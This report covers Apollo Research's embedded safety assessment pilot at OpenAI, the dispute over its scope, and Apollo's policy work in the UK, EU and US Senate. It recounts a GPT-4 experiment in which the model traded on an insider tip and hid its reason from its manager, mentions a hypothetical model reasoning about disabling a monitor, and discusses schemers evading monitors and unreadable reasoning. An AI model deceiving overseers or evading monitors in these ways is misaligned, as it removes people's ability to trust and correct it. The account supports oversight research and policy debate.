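Access to people is narrower than access to data. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI approves in advance which employees may talk to Apollo. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to more people. That helps when Apollo knows whom it needs, but it does little for an employee who wants to raise a problem quietly. Doing so was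 already nerve-racking after the October firings.

Apollo also cannot publish what it learns in these conversations unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an approved engineer told Apollo that a team retrained a model twice because the model had reasoned about disabling a monitor, Apollo would have to find the retraining in the records or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so publicly and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The rule is defensible because the engineer might have misremembered, and OpenAI may often prefer to confirm a claim than face the embarrassment of a public refusal. But the rule works well only if Apollo can see enough records to check most claims itself instead of depending on OpenAI's word.

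Apollo plans two public reports, according to the terms Mowshowitz quotes. One will cover whether training rewarded subversion, and the other evaluations, internal deployment and whether OpenAI would detect subversive reasoning. Each will set out Apollo's methods, its conclusions and any questions it could not assess. OpenAI can request redactions, even of the evidence for a conclusion, but not of findings that are merely unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions. OpenAI told NPR that assessors may publish after it has redacted confidential information, which sounds somewhat firmer than a right to request redactions.

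Apollo Research calls its right to explain the conditions and limits of its work "meta-transparency", and treats it as essential to the pilot. This right does not give Apollo any extra data, but it lets Apollo contradict OpenAI if the company presents a narrow check as a broad one. It improves on the terms of METR's June evaluation, where OpenAI's lawyers and press staff approved the text.

### The other three assessors

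METR's alignment assessment focuses on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. METR may sample checkpoints, records of what the model did in training and testing, and misalignment monitoring records from that run. It sets its own priorities within those limits and is explicitly looking for failures that OpenAI's existing tests and monitors missed. OpenAI and METR have also agreed in principle on another assessment of OpenAI's monitors.

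Goodfire's work is more like consulting than auditing, and Mowshowitz compares it to contract work for OpenAI. Goodfire's researchers will examine models' internals to help monitor and debug training runs. This will mainly benefit OpenAI's own staff, though Goodfire also plans to publish what it learns.

Transluce's terms with OpenAI are stricter than Apollo's in some ways and clearer in others. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work, starting in early December, to review OpenAI's own alignment evaluations. OpenAI covers computing costs, devices and workspace but pays Transluce nothing else, whereas Apollo generally charges for its work. Transluce can request more access during the pilot and will publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals. It may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A similar ban on Apollo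 would badly damage its planned report on internal deployment.

Transluce can also bypass OpenAI's management by taking disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will receive Transluce's findings without redactions, even when the public sees only part of them.

None of this amounts to employee-like access, and Transluce says so about its own pilot. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. The lack of Slack access matters because staff are likely to discuss a strange result there before anyone writes it up formally.

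The programme covers only OpenAI. Anthropic made its pledge first and has opened some of its internal systems to METR, which in November published an assessment of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. Apollo has tested Anthropic's models and the monitoring of its coding agents, but that work involved much less access than having six people inside the company for four months.

### The dispute over the pilot

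In early December, Alexander Meinke complained that OpenAI took the full scope of the assessment to be "one part of one model's training". This went further than Apollo's earlier objection that the terms fell short of its standard. Faisal (2026) reported in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, called the complaint a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo" and was disappointed that Apollo had tried to influence the decision during the talks.

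Meinke was talking about the full scope and Chen about the initial access, so OpenAI may have meant to start with one piece of training and widen the work later. But the access OpenAI had announced for the first stage already included several models and checkpoints, evaluation results and monitoring systems. If Meinke described OpenAI's position accurately, the company was offering less than it had announced even for that stage. Chen rejected Meinke's description but did not spell out the correct one in his published replies.

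Chen's complaint also shows that the two sides had not agreed on the pilot's scope when they announced it, or at least understood it differently. Announcing first was risky for Apollo, because OpenAI received much of the credit for inviting outsiders in before the scope was settled. Chen may well be right that Meinke was trying to put pressure on OpenAI. Apollo had few other ways to do so, short of withdrawing from the pilot.

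METR agreed to study a single training run, which can be enough because its question is about misbehaviour in that run. Apollo's four claims cover much more. If Apollo sees only one part of one model's training, it can say whether that part rewarded subversion, but not whether other parts did. It would learn almost nothing about what the model did after OpenAI began using it internally, or whether OpenAI's monitors would have noticed. In a memo quoted by Faisal, Nightingale also called the access insufficient for the claims Apollo is supposed to assess. Its researchers warned that Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive result, according to EconoTimes.

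The broader criticism, that Altman's promise remains unmet, is easier to judge. According to NPR, Korbak wrote on X that OpenAI wanted to "quietly walk back" an awkward overpromise. He had recently lost his job at OpenAI and is not neutral, but Transluce's description of its own terms supports him on the main point. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on frontier assurances, responded to such criticism by saying that assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. A spokesperson added that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that OpenAI expects to deepen the relationships over time.

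OpenAI's defence is reasonable if the arrangement is judged as a pilot. The company voluntarily admitted four credible groups, as Mowshowitz acknowledges, and starting small is a sensible way to learn how to protect secrets. The defence is weaker on whether OpenAI kept its word, because Altman promised a level of access and the company delivered a list of selected items. Faisal also notes that OpenAI cites voluntary arrangements like this one when it argues against government-led oversight, so a thin assessment would weaken that argument as well as bring bad press.

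Apollo and OpenAI were still negotiating on 5 December. If OpenAI does not widen the scope, Apollo still has the right to explain its limits and can publish reports that list most of its four claims as ones it could not assess.

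## How have Hobbhahn and Apollo worked with the UK, the EU and the US?

Apollo does not expect regulation to give outsiders access to developers' training runs in time, but it has lobbied governments since its first months. It has worked most closely with the UK, which named Apollo a partner in 2023 and showed its research at an international summit. In the EU, it has met officials at the AI Office, which supervises the makers of the largest models. In the US, Hobbhahn testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2026 and asked Congress to write embedded evaluations into law.

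### A partner of the British government

In 2023, the UK set up the Frontier AI Taskforce to build expertise on advanced AI inside government, and prepared to host the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that November. Apollo was a few months old when it sent the Taskforce its ideas for the summit. Apollo Research's *The UK AI Safety Summit* (2023) asked countries to work towards a shared classification of AI risks and a clear division of duties between developers, evaluators and the businesses that build on their models. It also called for countries to cooperate on enforcement, so that careful companies would not lose out to those that cut corners.

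Apollo's practical suggestions were more modest. It proposed that the Taskforce hold two expert roundtables before the summit, one on assessing a model's risks before training starts and the other on releasing models in stages. The experts would then write delegates a brief of at most four pages, including their disagreements. For the summit, Apollo proposed live demonstrations of dangerous AI behaviour and a panel on using compute, the computing power used to train a model, to decide which models need the most oversight.

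Apollo warned against relying too heavily on compute. Better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability, so increasingly capable models can fall below a fixed threshold. The EU's AI Act uses a compute threshold to presume that a model poses systemic risk, but it also lets the European Commission designate models below it.

A week later, Apollo Research published two recommendations for the Taskforce's future. The first concerned its possible role as an AI safety regulator, and the second was to focus on national security and systemic risk.

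The UK government announced its partnership with Apollo at the end of October. Computer Weekly reported that Apollo would help the Taskforce better understand the risks of losing human control over AI systems. Apollo and OpenMined, a non-profit that builds open-source tools for AI governance, brought the number of partner organisations to 11. In *Frontier AI Taskforce*, the Taskforce's chair, Hogarth, described a network covering biosecurity, cybersecurity and deceptive behaviour, which is Apollo's specialty.

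At the summit, members of the Taskforce presented an experiment by Apollo in which GPT-4 managed a simulated share portfolio for an invented firm whose managers were pressing for better results. A colleague gave it a tip about an unannounced merger. The model knew that management disapproved of insider trading, and nobody had told it to break the rules or lie, but it bought the shares and then hid the real reason from its manager.

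This demonstration suited ministers because they could follow it without knowing how a language model works. But it showed only that such behaviour was possible, not how often a real trading assistant would do the same. Hobbhahn told the BBC that his team had to search a little for a scenario like this, which he found slightly reassuring.

After the summit, the Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, which tests models and does research but does not have the regulatory role Apollo had raised. Apollo's second recommendation fits later events better, since the institute changed its name to the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025 and put more emphasis on national security. That was sixteen months later and under a different government, so Apollo's advice probably did not cause the change.

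The institute has also changed how Apollo works. The AI Security Institute said in its *Fourth progress report* that it had made its testing platform, Inspect, open source. Apollo adopted Inspect in November 2024, so a government body now maintains some of the tools Apollo depends on. When two evaluators use the same software, either can rerun the other's test and check whether a surprising result comes from the model or from a bug in the test. Such checks are a small part of the "science of evals" that Apollo had called for ten months before it adopted Inspect.

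Despite this relationship, some researchers at the institute have criticised work like Apollo's, questioning the rigour of scheming evaluations in general. This is healthy, because a government that buys or relies on such evaluations needs staff who can find fault with them.

### Europe's Code of Practice

The EU has gone further than the UK in asking developers to admit outside evaluators. Its AI Act requires companies that make the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce systemic risks. The Act describes these duties only in broad terms, and the Code of Practice gives the details. Independent experts drafted the Code between autumn 2024 and July 2025, and nearly a thousand companies, researchers, civil-society groups and others could comment on successive drafts. Signing is voluntary, but it gives developers a relatively simple way to show that they comply with the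 Act. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two developers Apollo has worked with most, both signed.

The Code's requirements for outside evaluation became stricter during drafting. The first draft, in November 2024, called for developers to enable independent expert assessment as appropriate, which left reluctant developers a lot of discretion. The third draft, in March 2025, required developers to obtain an external assessment before putting a model on the market, with some exceptions.

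The final Safety and Security chapter keeps this requirement but lets a developer skip it if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the process, or if the developer looked early for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. The second exception could matter a lot because few organisations can test for scheming. If they are all busy, a developer could honestly report that it found nobody.

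The final chapter also calls for evaluators to have adequate access, which can include a model's internal activations, its raw chain of thought and a version with few safeguards. Apollo and AVERI published a similar list in May 2026, but the resemblance isn't evidence that Apollo influenced the drafters, because the Code came first and many other researchers had asked for similar access.

There is little record of Apollo's contact with the EU. Apollo's governance team wrote in *Our Current Policy Positions*, a post that appears to date from mid-2024, that it had met individuals at the EU AI Office. If that date is right, the meetings took place before the first draft of the Code existed, so they may have influenced officials' views on evaluations but could not have been comments on the text. Charlotte Stix, Apollo's head of governance, knew Brussels well, having earlier coordinated the European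 Commission's expert group on AI.

Even a strict reading of the Code would give Apollo only part of what it wants. The Code calls for outside evaluation of models but not outside review of how developers trained them, and developers choose their own evaluators. Companies and evaluators will also often disagree about what counts as "adequate" access, as the dispute over Apollo's OpenAI pilot shows.

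The Act did not let the Commission fine makers of general-purpose models until August 2026. For the first year after the Code's publication, a developer that interpreted "adequate" narrowly therefore risked little more than questions from the AI Office. The meaning of "adequate" will depend largely on the first cases in which the Commission challenges a developer's interpretation.

### Hobbhahn before the Senate

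Apollo's early work in the US was more routine. Apollo sent comments to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that writes technical standards, and joined its AI Safety Institute Consortium. The consortium had more than 200 members, so membership is weak evidence of Apollo's influence.

Hobbhahn got a much more prominent platform on 30 September 2026, at a hearing of the Senate subcommittee on disaster management (Senate Committee on Homeland Security & Governmental Affairs, *Rogue AI*, 2026). The subcommittee, which the Republican Josh Hawley chairs, held the hearing in response to a wave of attacks by AI agents, above all the one on Hugging Face in July. Hawley had already written to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about plans to investigate the company and asked him to answer 16 questions by 1 October, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks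 fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms*. Altman declined an invitation to testify, Liu (2026) reported in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*.

The other witnesses were Chris Painter, METR's president; Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown; Kurt Gaudette of the industrial security firm Dragos; and Daniel Kokotajlo, who sits on Apollo's board. Two of the five witnesses therefore had formal roles at Apollo, so when they agreed, senators were not hearing two fully independent opinions.

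Hobbhahn argued that AI is becoming more capable faster than researchers are learning to control it. In his account of the testimony, he cites a task in which Anthropic's Claude had to speed up the code for training a small model. Claude made the code 3 times faster in May 2025 and 52 times faster in April 2026. He adds that Claude now leads 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. He also says that an unreleased OpenAI model resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, with a computer-verified proof.

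These figures are good evidence for the first half of his argument. The 26% is Anthropic's own estimate and depends on how the company defines leading a project, but even half that figure would be a big change in a few months. None of the three examples shows that a model schemes. For evidence of scheming, Hobbhahn relied on Apollo's research and on models' growing awareness of their situation. In *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, LaCasse quotes his warning that misaligned agents could one day hide their goals well enough to become "competent schemers". He also called scheming a new kind of insider threat. That comparison probably helped with a committee responsible for homeland security, because organisations already know that a trusted employee can do more damage than an outsider.

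Hobbhahn told the senators that the leading companies could build fully automated AI researchers within two years. In his *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) gave about a 50% chance that AI research will be automated by the end of 2028. The two forecasts are compatible, though only Kokotajlo's includes a probability to check later.

### "Minus 12 months"

The Democrat Ruben Gallego asked Hobbhahn how long it would be before people could no longer follow what AI systems write. According to Liu, Hobbhahn replied, "Minus 12 months," meaning that it had already happened. In the previous year, researchers studying one OpenAI model had seen reasoning that was not entirely in English and that they could not fully understand. The model was probably o3, which Apollo and OpenAI studied together in 2025.

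The answer is accurate but easy to overinterpret. Evaluators still learn a lot by reading what models write, and odd passages in one model's reasoning do not mean that models in general now think in a private language. Kokotajlo was more cautious, telling the subcommittee that for the past few years people could understand a model fairly well by reading its chain of thought, but that this period seemed to be ending.

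Gallego also asked how anyone could monitor such a system. Hobbhahn said that researchers have no reliable technical solution. Developers could train a second model to translate the reasoning, but he called that "a very brittle solution". One reason is that people could not check the translation against the original. If the translator made a mistake, or learned to leave out the alarming parts, its output might still look sensible.

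### Four recommendations

LaCasse gives the fullest press account of what Hobbhahn asked Congress to do:

1. Require developers to accept embedded evaluations by qualified independent researchers throughout a model's development.
2. Require monitoring and control mechanisms that prevent harm.
3. Keep models' chains of thought readable to humans.
4. Make AI training more like other engineering sciences, so that people can predict when a model might go rogue.

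The first recommendation would make Apollo less dependent on developers' goodwill. Under such a law, OpenAI could not decide on its own that the assessment covers only one part of one model's training. The law's effect would depend largely on who decides which researchers are qualified and who assigns them to a company.

The third recommendation probably needs a law the most. Writing out every step of reasoning in plain English may be slower than using a compressed format that only the model can use. A company that insists on English could lose customers to one that does not, even if both would prefer readable reasoning. A law could bind both companies, but it would not guarantee that the readable reasoning is honest, and legislators would have to define "readable" precisely enough to test.

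The fourth recommendation is harder to turn into a law because Congress can't guarantee that any research it funds into why models misbehave will succeed.

Apollo would also profit from the first two, because legal requirements for embedded evaluations and monitoring would enlarge the market for its evaluations and for Watcher. This doesn't make the advice wrong, and Apollo was calling for independent audits in 2023, long before it had a product. But senators should treat Hobbhahn partly as an executive in the industry those requirements would help create.

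### The argument about China

Several senators worried that stricter rules would help China. According to Liu, the Democrat Gary Peters said that policymakers were caught "between a rock and a hard place", and the Republican Joni Ernst expected that China would not pause if the US did. But Gallego found it odd to assume that a government that severely restricts the internet and social media would let rogue AI agents operate freely.

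This worry applies much more to Kokotajlo's proposals than to Hobbhahn's. Kokotajlo wants the government to move computing power away from the race to automate AI research. He cites estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each spend around half their compute on AI research and development, and gives 10% as an example of a lower share. Such a cut would deliberately slow both companies. Hobbhahn's recommendations, as reporters described them, would let outsiders inspect the work while it continues. Inspections have drawbacks too, but they don't have to delay a release.

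A senator who fears China would therefore have to concede less to accept Hobbhahn's position. But if an embedded evaluator found that a model was good at scheming, somebody would still have to stop or delay it, and the objection about China would then apply again.

### What Congress did next

Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy quickly introduced a bill to make the operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking, Graham (2026) reported on 1 October in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reported that Hawley was already promoting the bill at the hearing, which put him at odds with much of his party and the White House. The bill therefore did not originate with Hobbhahn's testimony.

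The Taiwanese reporter 葉 (2026) describes the bill in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*. It would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. An operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes damage. A developer would be liable if it failed to take reasonable precautions and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. Federal and state attorneys general could bring cases.

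This approach is closer to Ohm's testimony than to Hobbhahn's, because Ohm had also suggested changing the same law. Liability punishes a company after the damage, whereas embedded evaluations are meant to find the problem first. Liability could still give developers a reason to hire evaluators even if no law required them, because a developer accused of carelessness would want to show that outsiders had tested its agent. But an unfavorable report could also prove in court that the company knew about the danger. The words "should have known" reduce the temptation to avoid testing, though lawyers may still advise companies not to put unwelcome findings in writing.

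IAPP thought AI safety legislation was unlikely to pass before the November elections. By early December, House Democrats were planning to investigate AI companies and push for new rules (Johnson, 2026, *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*). Republicans complained that the government was not enforcing existing laws.

Congress could also leave the testing to government staff, though outside evaluators like Apollo would still be useful. An administration that wants good news about American AI could put pressure on government testers, just as a developer can put pressure on the evaluators it pays. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that officials at the Commerce Department's AI safety centre, an independent division, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

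Apollo has so far gained more access through voluntary promises than through any law. Those promises led to the OpenAI pilot within two months of the hearing, but did not settle what Apollo could see inside the company.

### Access to officials and influence on policy

The UK named Apollo as a partner, Taskforce staff presented its experiment at Bletchley Park, and a US Senate subcommittee invited its chief executive to testify. These events show that officials in both countries considered Apollo worth hearing. The UK partnership is the strongest evidence, because a government that chooses an organisation for a specific task has a clearer need for it than a committee filling a panel of five.

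Besides the EU AI Office and the UK institute, Apollo Research lists contacts with Singapore's media and technology regulator, the United Nations' advisory body on AI and "a range of relevant US institutions". It says that it gave them tailored recommendations, but does not name a decision that changed as a result. Such meetings can matter a lot without leaving a public trace, but they can also achieve little.

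In the same post, Apollo set out five positions that recurred in those conversations, and governments have since moved towards some of them. Apollo said that evaluations alone cannot guarantee safety, and that developers should test models throughout their life cycle, including before using them internally. It wanted governments to compare evaluation results with records of later accidents, so that they could stop paying for tests that fail to predict harm. It also wanted a code of conduct and eventually certification for outside evaluators, and international monitoring of AI capabilities.

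The EU now asks signatories of its Code to use outside evaluators, which fits Apollo's hope for a larger evaluation sector. But many other organisations were also pushing for outside evaluation, and the drafters had their own reasons to want independent checks. The proposal to compare evaluations with accidents is more distinctive, so if a government adopted it and cited Apollo, that would be much better evidence of influence than a list of meetings.
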